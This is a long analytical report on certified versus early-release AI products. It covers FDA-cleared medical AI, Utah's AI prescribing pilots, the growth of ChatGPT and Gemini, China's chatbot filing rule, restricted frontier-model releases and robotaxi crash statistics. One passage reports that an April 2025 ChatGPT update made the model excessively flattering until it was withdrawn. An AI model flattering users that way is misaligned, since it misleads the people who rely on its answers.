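- In 2023 they discussed the product's intended use, pilot results and the design of the main trial.
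- In 2024 the subject was how accurate the software had to be.
- In 2025 it was whether the software would be useful to clinicians, and how to study the people using it.

Part of the difficulty was that depression has no reliable test. The retina test could be compared with a specialist reading centre, but Kintsugi had to compare its software with a clinical interview. Chang's slides list that interview's reliability as 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a reference that noisy, even a perfect program looks wrong much of the time, and the regulator can't easily set a pass mark. AI that predicts anything else that lacks a reliable test will face the same problem.

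*It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reports that Kintsugi ran out of money before its final FDA submission, after government shutdowns had slowed the process. The FDA never rejected the company. One financing offer was about $50,000 a week in exchange for $1 million in equity. Chang refused such terms and released most of the technology for free. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, a closing letter to partners, Chang blamed "timing and luck" and a distressed market.

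Pear Therapeutics did what Kintsugi was trying to do. It had three FDA-authorized prescription apps for addiction and insomnia, and went public at a valuation of $1.6 billion. Innolitics reports that Pear had $12.7 million in revenue and $136 million in expenses. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and its assets sold for about $6 million. Akili, whose authorized product was a video game for children with ADHD, took in $114,000 in one quarter of 2023 and spent $15.3 million. Better Therapeutics laid off its entire staff eight months after the FDA authorized its diabetes app.

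Innolitics, a consultancy, attributes these failures to the FDA and insurers wanting different evidence. The FDA wants controlled trials, which show that a product works under good conditions, while insurers want to see that it works with ordinary patients and saves money. A company can collect the evidence insurers want only after authorization, when it may have spent most of its capital on the trials. The explanation is plausible, but Innolitics sells advice on getting through the FDA, and it lists only failures. The heart analysis also needed authorization, and insurers pay for it. The analysis may spare a patient an invasive test, and that saving is easier to show than the saving from an app that reduces relapses.

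### Tools that spread without review

AI note-taking software listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The FDA generally doesn't treat software that only does paperwork as a medical device. The Permanente Medical Group in California reported that 7,260 of its doctors had used such software in about 2.5 million visits by the end of 2024. In little more than a year, AI note-taking at this one group covered many times more visits than all the AI services that Wu and colleagues found in eight years of national claims.

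OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions from medical journals. It is free to verified clinicians and earns its money from advertising. The company says that more than 40% of American doctors use it daily and that it handled about 18 million consultations in December 2025. These figures are consistent with each other, since 40% of roughly a million doctors asking two questions every working day would ask about 17 million a month. However, the company has an incentive to report high usage to investors.

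General chatbots reach the most people. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. Many of those questions are about insurance bills or a cold, so the total isn't comparable with a count of diagnostic tests. Innolitics notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all state that their health products are "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Hippocratic AI, which describes its patient-facing software as "non-diagnostic", has had more than 115 million patient interactions.

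Uncertified products differ from certified ones in much more than the lack of a review. Note-taking software saves the doctor who buys it an hour of work in the evening. A certified eye test benefits a patient who doesn't go blind ten years later, and saves money for whichever insurer covers that patient by then. Certified products also tend to do harder things. A doctor can judge a draft of the notes without a clinical trial because they were at the appointment.

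Doctors supervise note-taking software much as drivers supervise a Level 2 car, and they supervise OpenEvidence the same way as long as they check its references. A patient alone with a chatbot has no such supervisor and usually can't tell a good answer from one that only sounds good. Chatbots have still spread fastest of all, so the lack of a supervisor hasn't slowed adoption as it did with robotaxis, perhaps because the harm from a wrong answer about a rash comes later and where others don't see it.

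General models may also start to compete directly with certified devices. Hunt and colleagues gave the retina task to four chatbots from 2024. The best, GPT-4o, caught 88% of cases but cleared only 63% of healthy eyes, far below LumineticsCore's 90.7%, even though the chatbots' test was easier. Those models are now two years old. If a newer model matched the certified device, a company would still need FDA authorization to sell it for this purpose, but a clinic or patient could already upload a photograph to it.

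The FDA cleared UpDoc's diabetes app, which uses a language model, in December 2025, although Mesko writes that no authorized device uses one. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, patients talk to the language model while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose under a plan that their doctor has set. The FDA put the app in the same category as existing drug dose calculators, so UpDoc avoided most of the extra cost that Stern found for the first device of a new type.

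A therapy chatbot has no such category to join. In November 2025, Mintz's *FDA Flux* (2025) set out recommendations that makers of generative AI for mental health run randomized trials and be barred from the 510(k) route. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for public comment on how to regulate generative AI devices. A start-up that wants to certify a therapy chatbot has to guess what the trial should look like, as Kintsugi did.

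### What approval buys

| | FDA authorization | Main source of money | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart blood-flow analysis | Yes | Insurers, at about $930 (Medicare, 2021) | The most-billed AI service |
| LumineticsCore | Yes | Insurers, at about $45 (Medicare, 2021) | A tiny share of diabetes patients tested |
| Pear's apps | Yes | Investors | Bankrupt in 2023 |
| Woebot | No | Investors | App closed in 2025 |
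| Kintsugi | No, never filed | Investors | Closed by early 2026 |
| OpenEvidence | No | Advertisers and investors | About 18 million consultations in a month |

The main benefit of approval is the chance to be paid by insurers. The American Medical Association, which issues billing codes, generally requires FDA clearance before it gives a device-based service a permanent code. Most cleared AI products still don't get one. *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* counts only two with permanent codes, the heart analysis and the eye test. Others had temporary codes, which let a clinic record the service but don't guarantee payment, according to *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*. The price of a service with a permanent code is set separately, and price accounted for most of the difference between the two products.

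In hospital purchasing, approval acts much like a minimum requirement. Every scan-reading product on offer should have it, so it doesn't help a hospital choose between them. The hospital still has to find out whether the software works on its own scanners and patients. Software outside the FDA's rules doesn't need approval, and hospitals buy it based on price, convenience and how well it fits their records system.

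FDA authorization gives less legal protection than many buyers might suppose. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), premarket approval has blocked many state-law injury claims against device makers, but 510(k) clearance generally does not block them. Only about 1.3% of the AI devices on the FDA's list have premarket approval. Doctors who use LumineticsCore have legal cover because the maker promised it in a contract. A maker can offer that promise more safely when a trial has measured how often its product is wrong, so certification may help indirectly.

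### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying something between the FDA's process and no review. In January 2026 the state began letting an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. On 5 October a second pilot began, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin, and that oversight loosens in three steps:

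1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
3. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

This is staged release under a state's supervision. The state gives permission first, but most of the evidence comes from real use. In 2025, before either pilot began, Hunt and colleagues proposed a similar approach in which state medical boards could test a general AI model on one task and then license it for that task, much as they license physician assistants. Prescribing is a natural place to start because states already decide who may prescribe, although a state can't exempt a company from federal device law.

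These samples are large enough to catch common mistakes but not rare ones. If the AI made a serious error in one prescription in 100, there would be a 37% chance that the first 100 patients included none. By the 500th patient, that chance would be under 1%. An error that hurts one patient in 5,000 would probably go unnoticed in both steps, and the weekly sample might not catch it for a long time. Missing such an error matters little for acne creams, whose worst effect is usually irritation, but it matters more for renewals of heart or diabetes drugs, where the danger is that a patient's kidney function has changed since a doctor last checked it.

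## Adoption of frontier models

No frontier model has gone through the kind of certification that cars and medical devices face, so nobody can compare sales of certified and uncertified chatbots. The available comparisons are weaker. In 2022, OpenAI and Google had similar technology, but Google was more cautious about releasing it. In China, companies had to file their chatbots with regulators before releasing them to the public. In 2026, some developers offered their strongest models only to selected users.

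### ChatGPT and Google's delay

Google announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021. The public couldn't use it until August 2022, and then only through a trial app with a few narrow demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public for free on 30 November 2022, as a "research preview". A few weeks later Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would do more damage to its reputation.

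Google then hurried to announce its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, with a promotional example that contained a mistake about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to American and British users on 21 March, less than four months after ChatGPT but 22 months after Google announced LaMDA.

Google was more cautious than OpenAI partly because it had a search business to protect, while OpenAI had almost no consumer business to lose. This selection effect makes it hard to say how a less cautious Google would have done.

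Releasing early didn't guarantee success either. Two weeks before ChatGPT's release, Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, but took down the public demonstration after three days because it produced convincing nonsense. Anthropic, by contrast, trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

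### Users of ChatGPT and Gemini

Bard became Gemini in 2024. The two companies publish different kinds of user count.

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users | Gemini app, monthly users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Autumn 2025 | 800 million | 650 million |
| Early 2026 | Over 900 million | Over 750 million |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | 950 million |
| September–October 2026 | 1.2 billion | Over 1 billion |

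The last ChatGPT figure comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as reported in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (Rocha, 2026). Rijo (2026) compiled the Gemini figures from Alphabet's results in a table in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

A weekly user count is harder to reach than the same monthly count because someone who opens an app once a month appears in every monthly count but in only about one weekly count in four. If half of Gemini's billion users opened it every week and the other half once a month, its weekly figure would be roughly 620 million, about half of ChatGPT's. Google hasn't published the real split, although it said in July that daily users had tripled in a year, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Gemini Reaches 950 Million Monthly Active Users*.

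By these counts, ChatGPT grew by 50% in the year to autumn 2026 and Gemini by 54%, so the gap hardly closed. But ChatGPT's growth was uneven. The Information reported in late July that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had planned. It then added about 200 million in two months.

This matters for the market-share figures, because most of them stop in early summer.

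| Measure | Date (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the assistant market (Sensor Tower) | May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Share of prompts, US (Comscore) | June | 50% | 30% | Not given here |
| Preferred tool, US users (YouGov) | July | 33.7% | 18.2% | Not given here |
| Share of web and app sessions, six chatbots (Graphite) | September | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

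ChatGPT leads on every measure, but its share ranges from a third to four fifths depending on the measure. The Sensor Tower figures come from EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*, which dates the start of the decline in ChatGPT's share to September 2025. That share fell fastest in Comscore's data, from 70% in January to 50% in June, but Rijo notes that Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes or margins of error.

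The Graphite estimate differs from the others. According to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), ChatGPT had 61.35 billion sessions in September, or about 12 per weekly user per week. Gemini had fewer than 7.6 billion sessions for its billion monthly users, or under eight per user for the month. Part of that difference is probably real, but part may come from Google's assistant being built into phones, where people can use it without visiting a website or opening an app that a traffic company would track.

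Graphite also found that ChatGPT's sessions were flat from July 2025 to June 2026 and began rising again in July. The spring figures, which led to many headlines about the end of ChatGPT's dominance, therefore came near the end of that flat period.

### How much of the early lead lasted

Four years after launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT is still the largest chatbot, and people seem to use it far more often than its rivals. This looks like a first-mover advantage, but it has shrunk. EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of American users in which the share who preferred ChatGPT fell by 5.9 percentage points between February and July 2026, while the share who preferred Gemini rose by 6.8.

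Distribution is the most likely reason Google caught up as much as it did. *Three Bets on AIs Future* (Charles River Associates, 2026) reports that 87.4% of Gemini's mobile users are on Android, Google's mobile operating system, compared with 62.5% of Claude's. Google could put its assistant in front of people who had never looked for one, while OpenAI had to persuade each user to come to it.

Better models probably helped too. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, Alphabet reported much higher engagement per user after it launched Gemini 3. Separating the two causes would require comparing Gemini's growth on Android and on iPhones after the same model upgrade. If quality were the main cause, growth should have been similar on both.

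Switching between chatbots is also easy. Fortune (2026) reported data from the analytics firm Apptopia showing that one in five AI users had more than one app. A ChatGPT user can open Gemini in a few seconds, whereas a driver who has paid for Tesla's software would have to buy another car to try a rival's. An early lead in chatbots should therefore shrink faster than one in driver assistance, unless a chatbot's stored memory of its user makes leaving harder.

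Google's caution doesn't seem to have hurt its main business. Search revenue grew by 17% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). More than a billion people a month also use AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of Google's search engine. The Gemini app's figures don't include AI Mode, so a comparison of chatbot apps understates how many people Google's models reach.

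A start-up that had waited as long as Google would have had no search engine or phone system to fall back on. Anthropic is the nearest case. Its share of generative AI web traffic was only 1.6% in spring 2025, but had risen to 8.9% by 26 May 2026, according to PPC Land (2026). A cautious start-up can therefore recover, but Anthropic's consumer product was minor for two years first, and the company had investors willing to fund it through that period.

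User counts also don't measure profit. When ChatGPT had just over 900 million weekly users, OpenAI reported more than 50 million subscribers, or about one in 18 users. User counts don't reflect backlash either, such as the lawsuits against OpenAI and Italy's temporary block of ChatGPT in 2023.

### China's filing rule

The first approvals under China's filing rule took effect on 31 August 2023. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, opened Ernie Bot to the public that day and said it had answered more than 33 million questions in the first 24 hours. Ernie Bot had been available by invitation since March, so this was a staged release whose last step required regulatory approval.

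If early approval gave a lasting advantage, the companies in the first group to be approved should still be ahead. That group included Baidu, ByteDance, and the start-ups Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax. The model behind ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, was approved in that group, although Doubao is sometimes described as a late entrant that overtook Baidu's Ernie Bot. DeepSeek did enter late. It was founded only in July 2023, and its app became popular in January 2025.

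In September 2025 the Chinese research firm QuestMobile counted about 172 million monthly users for Doubao's app and 145 million for DeepSeek's. Ernie's app was far behind both, although Ernie and Doubao were approved on the same date and DeepSeek arrived more than a year later. These figures are over a year old, and Alibaba has since entered with its Qwen app, so the order may have changed.

ByteDance could promote Doubao through Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, much as Google used Android. DeepSeek advertised little and gained users with a free model that performed about as well as expensive American ones. Baidu charged for its best model from late 2023 and made it free only in March 2025. By then it had added DeepSeek's model to its own search engine.

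The comparison is a little unfair to Baidu, because many people use Ernie inside its search app. In January 2026 Baidu claimed more than 200 million monthly users for that built-in assistant. Whether Ernie failed or its use shifted to the search app depends on which count is used, and the same problem affects Google's figures.

The approval requirement kept Chinese rivals out only briefly. Regulators had accepted 117 services by spring 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. Every serious domestic competitor was approved, so the filing no longer distinguished one product from another the way FDA clearance does among scan-reading programs.

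The rule probably mattered more for foreign companies. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and Chinese companies haven't had to beat any American chatbot there. That protection helped the whole Chinese industry, but it doesn't show that users prefer a certified chatbot, because they had no legal uncertified alternative.

### Restricted releases in 2026

During 2026 some developers stopped offering their strongest models to everyone at once. In April, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to Project Glasswing, a group that included large technology companies and about 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic said the model had found serious security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted the makers of important software to fix such flaws before models with similar abilities became widely available.

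Google took a similar approach with Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it the company's strongest frontier model, and Rijo reports that Google first released it only to trusted cyber defenders, which suggests the same worry about hacking. Developers also keep some models entirely for their own use, and outsiders can't count these models or measure what they would have earned.

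These restrictions resemble Europe's Article 39 route for cars, except that the developer chooses the first users and decides when the trial has gone well enough.

Nobody has published a good measure of the commercial cost of withholding a model, but the available evidence suggests it has been small for consumer products. In the month to 26 May 2026, soon after Anthropic restricted Mythos, Claude's share of web traffic rose from 6.0% to 8.9%. Something else was clearly driving that growth, since Comscore had already recorded Claude's use more than doubling between February and March. Still, Anthropic was gaining users faster than its rivals while withholding its best model.

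Most people don't use the strongest models. From 9 October, Google's free accounts had only Flash-Lite, its lightest Gemini model, and Gemini 4 Argon, released four days later, was available only to paying consumers. Free users lost nothing when Google restricted Carbon, but subscribers and the companies that pay to build Google's models into their own software did. Their use had grown by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (pieces of text) a minute, while Carbon was still closed to most of them.

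A restriction can even work as advertising. Carbon took first place on an independent index of model performance while most customers couldn't try it.

The harm from delaying the model itself depends on how long it stays ahead. A hypothetical device that sells for ten years loses a fifth of that time to a two-year review. If a frontier model leads its rivals for only six months, a two-month restriction uses up a third of that time. Google released Argon and Carbon 15 days apart. A 150-day review, the FDA's target for a new kind of device, would often end after the developer had replaced the model.

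That is a strong commercial argument against copying device rules for frontier models, but a weaker one against short checks. It is weaker still if every leading developer has to pass them, because then no developer can get ahead by releasing without them.

Project Glasswing also cost Anthropic money directly, because the company promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. Much of the benefit went to people who never paid Anthropic, such as anyone whose browser became safer. In Henry and colleagues' terms, this is a large uncaptured benefit, and firms tend to provide too little of such benefits unless reputation or fear of regulation gives them enough reason to provide more.

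### OpenAI's case for learning through deployment

OpenAI has argued since before ChatGPT that developers should release increasingly capable models and learn from each one. Altman's main reasons, which he gave in February 2023, were that small steps give people and governments time to adapt and avoid a situation in which the world has only one chance to get a very powerful system right. OpenAI adds that laboratory tests can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse a model.

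OpenAI's best evidence for the last point came from GPT-3, an earlier model that it offered to developers through a controlled service. The company had worried mostly about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported finding much more varied misuse, including spam for dubious medical products, which testing for disinformation alone would have missed.

"Gradual" here refers more to the models than to the users. OpenAI takes small steps from one model to the next, but since late 2022 it has typically opened each new model to a very large public within days or weeks. Staged release gradually widens access to a single model. A developer could accept OpenAI's whole argument for small steps and still release each model to 100,000 people first.

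Suppose a fault in a model harms one user in 100,000. A release to 300,000 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. A release to a billion people raises that chance by only five points and would harm about 10,000 of them. But the smaller release works only if somebody notices the case. A developer that sees only the text of a conversation may need hundreds of cases before it spots a pattern, and a small group of testers won't include every language, age or criminal purpose.

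OpenAI's April 2025 update to ChatGPT provides evidence for both strategies. The update made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later after users complained. Public use exposed the fault quickly, and the company could reverse it. But OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had said before launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. It released the update anyway because other measurements looked good, including a trial in which users liked the new version. Acting on the testers' concerns could have kept the fault from reaching hundreds of millions of people.

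Critics also point to the effect on rivals. In October 2023 Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, and two co-authors contrasted Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back with the hurried corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere. Google's Bard announcement fits that description. Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI asked forecasters how the release might speed up the race. The forecasters recommended waiting another six months and publicizing it less. OpenAI released the model in March 2023, after about six months of safety work but without the further delay.

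Defenders of early public release reply that competitors would have released their chatbots anyway, and that the public learned about the technology while it was still fairly weak. That is plausible but hard to test, since Google had held LaMDA back for a year and a half with no sign that it was about to release it to the public.

The disagreement also concerns OpenAI's own history. In 2019 it released GPT-2, a much weaker model, in four sizes over nine months because it feared misuse. In March 2025 it described that caution as out of proportion to the danger. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at the company, objected that GPT-2 had been a good example of learning step by step and sharing findings at each stage. He was concerned that the burden of proof would fall on those who warn of danger, and that a company that treats warnings as alarmist until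 the danger is obvious will release each model quickly until one does serious damage.

Learning through deployment works best for faults that are visible, limited and easy to reverse, such as flattery or spam. It works badly for a model that can break into computer systems, because one successful attack may do permanent harm and the attacker has a strong reason to hide it. Withdrawing the model afterwards doesn't return stolen data. Anthropic's and Google's restrictions in 2026 both began with hacking ability, while their ordinary chatbots stayed open to everyone.

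## Crash, recall and harm records

Harm rates for certified and early-release products would help anyone choosing between the two strategies. The rates of the worst harms are usually known only after release, because proving a low death rate takes far more testing than a developer can do without customers.

### How much testing can prove

Suppose a car has a fixed chance r of a fatal crash in each mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is tiny. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record solves

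e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 = 2.996, so r ≈ 3/n

If a system drives n miles with no event, its event rate is below 3/n per mile with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. Likewise, a hospital that tries a program on 300 patients without a serious error has shown only that the error rate is below about 1%.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The distance changes with the death rate:

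| Period | US deaths per 100 million miles | Death-free miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| January–June 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |

NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives the 2025 rate, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives the latest one. The full-year rate is probably better to use, since the rate for the first half of 2025 (1.05) was also lower than the rate for the whole year.

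The required mileage grows with each death. With one death the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with two it becomes 6.3, so a fleet with two deaths would need about 570 million miles at the 2025 rate. Measuring a death rate takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to record 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%.

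Common harms take fewer miles to rule out. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury are enough to show that a car does no worse. California's minimum of 50,000 miles per testing phase is far below that. Two phases without a crash would show only that a car has fewer than about 30 crashes per million miles, while human drivers have about two reported crashes over the same distance.

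A certifier therefore has to rely on indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo, for example, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one driver. Waymo reported that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

Paying customers make it affordable to drive so many miles. Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo (2026). At that rate, they cover in about 16 months a distance that would have taken test cars 12.5 years.

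The formula also assumes that the car, its software and the kind of road stay the same from the first mile to the last. One contributor to the engineers' mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that this is normally false but still finds the calculation useful, because if the evidence is insufficient even when nothing changes, the claim of safety is certainly too strong.

### Waymo's record

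Through June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix (92 million), the San Francisco Bay Area (82 million), Los Angeles (67 million), Austin (21 million) and Atlanta (9 million). It compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

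| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% fewer |

Three serious crashes is a small count that chance alone could have changed. A fleet that averages anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over this distance could plausibly have had three, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%.

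Waymo has had no serious crash in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta. By the rule of three, its serious-crash rate is below 0.04 per million miles in Los Angeles, where the human rate is 0.15, and below 0.14 in Austin, where the human rate is 0.17. In Atlanta, where Waymo has driven fewer miles, the limit is 0.35 and the human rate is 0.22, so the absence of serious crashes there doesn't yet show that Waymo is safer.

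Waymo builds the human benchmark roughly like this:

1. It takes police-reported crashes and total miles for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, and leaves out freeways.
2. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had one in 100. A robotaxi company counts from the driver's side, so the human figure has to do the same.
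3. It raises the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries.
4. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes.
5. From its own reports to NHTSA it counts every crash in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, whoever was at fault.

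Waymo doesn't count crashes in which nothing touched its car. Police data also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, so robotaxis and human drivers are treated the same way. But nobody knows whether robotaxis provoke more of these crashes than people do, for instance by stopping suddenly in front of a line of traffic.

Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison using this method in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The largest gains were at intersections. The latest figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. Waymo does least well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169, and these now make up almost half of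 its injury crashes.

### Independent checks on Waymo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with the 977 crashes that driverless-car companies reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They discarded about a quarter, such as scrapes in parking garages and crashes in which a person was driving. They then read the remaining reports and judged that a reasonable person would not have called the police about 78% of those crashes.

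That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was slightly higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven very few miles.

San Francisco is the most useful case because the two studies disagree so much about the human drivers there.

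| Injury crashes per million miles, San Francisco | Human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's calculation (to June 2026) | 6.71 | 0.67 | 90% fewer |
| IIHS's calculation (to 2024) | 1.27 | 0.31 | 76% fewer |

Waymo's human benchmark is five times as high as IIHS's. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, because IIHS used the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the crowded districts where its cars work. I think Waymo's approach is better, since a taxi in the city center shouldn't be judged against drivers in quiet suburbs. Still, this modeling choice affects the exact percentage a good deal, though not the direction of the result.

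Empty cars are a harder problem, because they have no occupants to injure. IIHS found nobody aboard in 48% of the driverless Waymo crashes it counted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated the effect across all driverless operators. Among crashes above a set level of severity, someone was hurt in 66% of those involving human drivers but only 28% of those involving driverless cars. The driverless figure rose to 44% when Jang counted only cars with a passenger, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

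Waymo replies that its injury count includes people outside the car, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Its airbag crashes are also down by 82%, which is a good answer. As a rough correction, Jang's figures suggest that Waymo would have had about 1.6 times as many injury crashes if every car had carried a passenger, or about 285 instead of 183. That would lower the reduction from 82% to 72%. Also removing the adjustment for unreported human crashes would lower it to 59%, which is surely too low because people do fail to report crashes.

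Jang also found that, in the federal data, using towing as a sign of a serious crash makes robotaxis look worse than they are. Only the driverless car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, although the driverless car is usually standing still when it gets hit. Operators tow cars with damaged sensors that a person would have driven home.

Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo to compare Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a human-driver baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims. Human Progress reports nine property damage claims and two injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26. Liability claims are made against whoever seems to be at fault, so they reflect blame more closely than crash counts do.

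The same study answers Koopman's objection that the fair comparison is with new cars. Waymo (2024) reports 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars of recent model years, compared with 88% and 92% fewer than all cars. That implies newer cars have roughly a fifth fewer claims than average, which matters but is much too small to explain Waymo's advantage. Both injury claims were still open when the study appeared, and Waymo was a partner in it.

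Other criticisms are harder to answer with the existing data. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, notes that the cars stay on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, that there have been few severe crashes, and that most of the data come from Waymo or its partners. IIHS adds that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car could beat that average and still drive worse than a careful person.

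Crash counts also miss dangerous behavior that doesn't hurt anyone. CBT News describes a string of recent Waymo recalls, including one in December 2025 over cars that drove past stopped school buses. A car can do that many times without hitting a child. Recalls of this kind usually mean a software update for the whole fleet, so the number of recalls is a poor measure of how many people were in danger.

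### Deaths

Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical comparison, but a rough one is possible. The national rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles counts people killed, while Waymo's method counts every vehicle involved, whoever was at fault, so a two-car crash counts twice. In IIHS's data, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in Waymo's areas, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, about six vehicles would be in fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

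At least two people died in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo during 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck the rider. If those were the only two deaths, the chance of seeing so few at the human rate is about 6%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The human rate may also be somewhat too high for this comparison, since it includes faster roads than Waymo mostly uses. Waymo's record on deaths therefore looks good but doesn't yet establish an advantage over human drivers.

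The record also leaves out Cruise, which failed. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, 38 of them in 2023. Cruise never published its mileage in as much detail as Waymo does, but it said in autumn 2023 that it had driven about five million driverless miles. That is roughly eight crashes per million miles, about six times Waymo's rate. The gap partly reflects location, because Cruise drove mainly in San Francisco, where busy streets have more crashes. Even so, leaving Cruise out makes robotaxis look safer than they have been.

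Waymo's cars may be improving with use. Their police-reportable crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but the 2023 rate is based on only 16 crashes, so the drop could be due to chance.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla said in November 2025 that drivers using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in North America went about 5.1 million miles between major collisions, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. The claim that the software is seven times safer comes from this comparison. Tesla's finance chief and board chair have claimed it is ten times safer.

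Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in June 2026 to examine these claims. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), draws on a Reuters investigation and makes four objections to Tesla's method:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, then compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader category that includes many milder crashes.
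- It compared its fairly new cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older.
- It counted a crash against the software only if the software was on within five seconds of impact. NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds.
- It relied on data that the cars send automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may never enter the count.

The last objection is why the senators call the data self-selected, since the worst crashes are the most likely to be missing. The mismatched categories probably matter most. If, hypothetically, only half of the towed cars had an airbag deployment, the advantage would fall from seven times to three and a half. Car age matters less. If newer cars crash about a fifth less often, as the Swiss Re figures suggest, correcting for age alone would still leave Tesla's drivers with a nearly sixfold advantage over the average.

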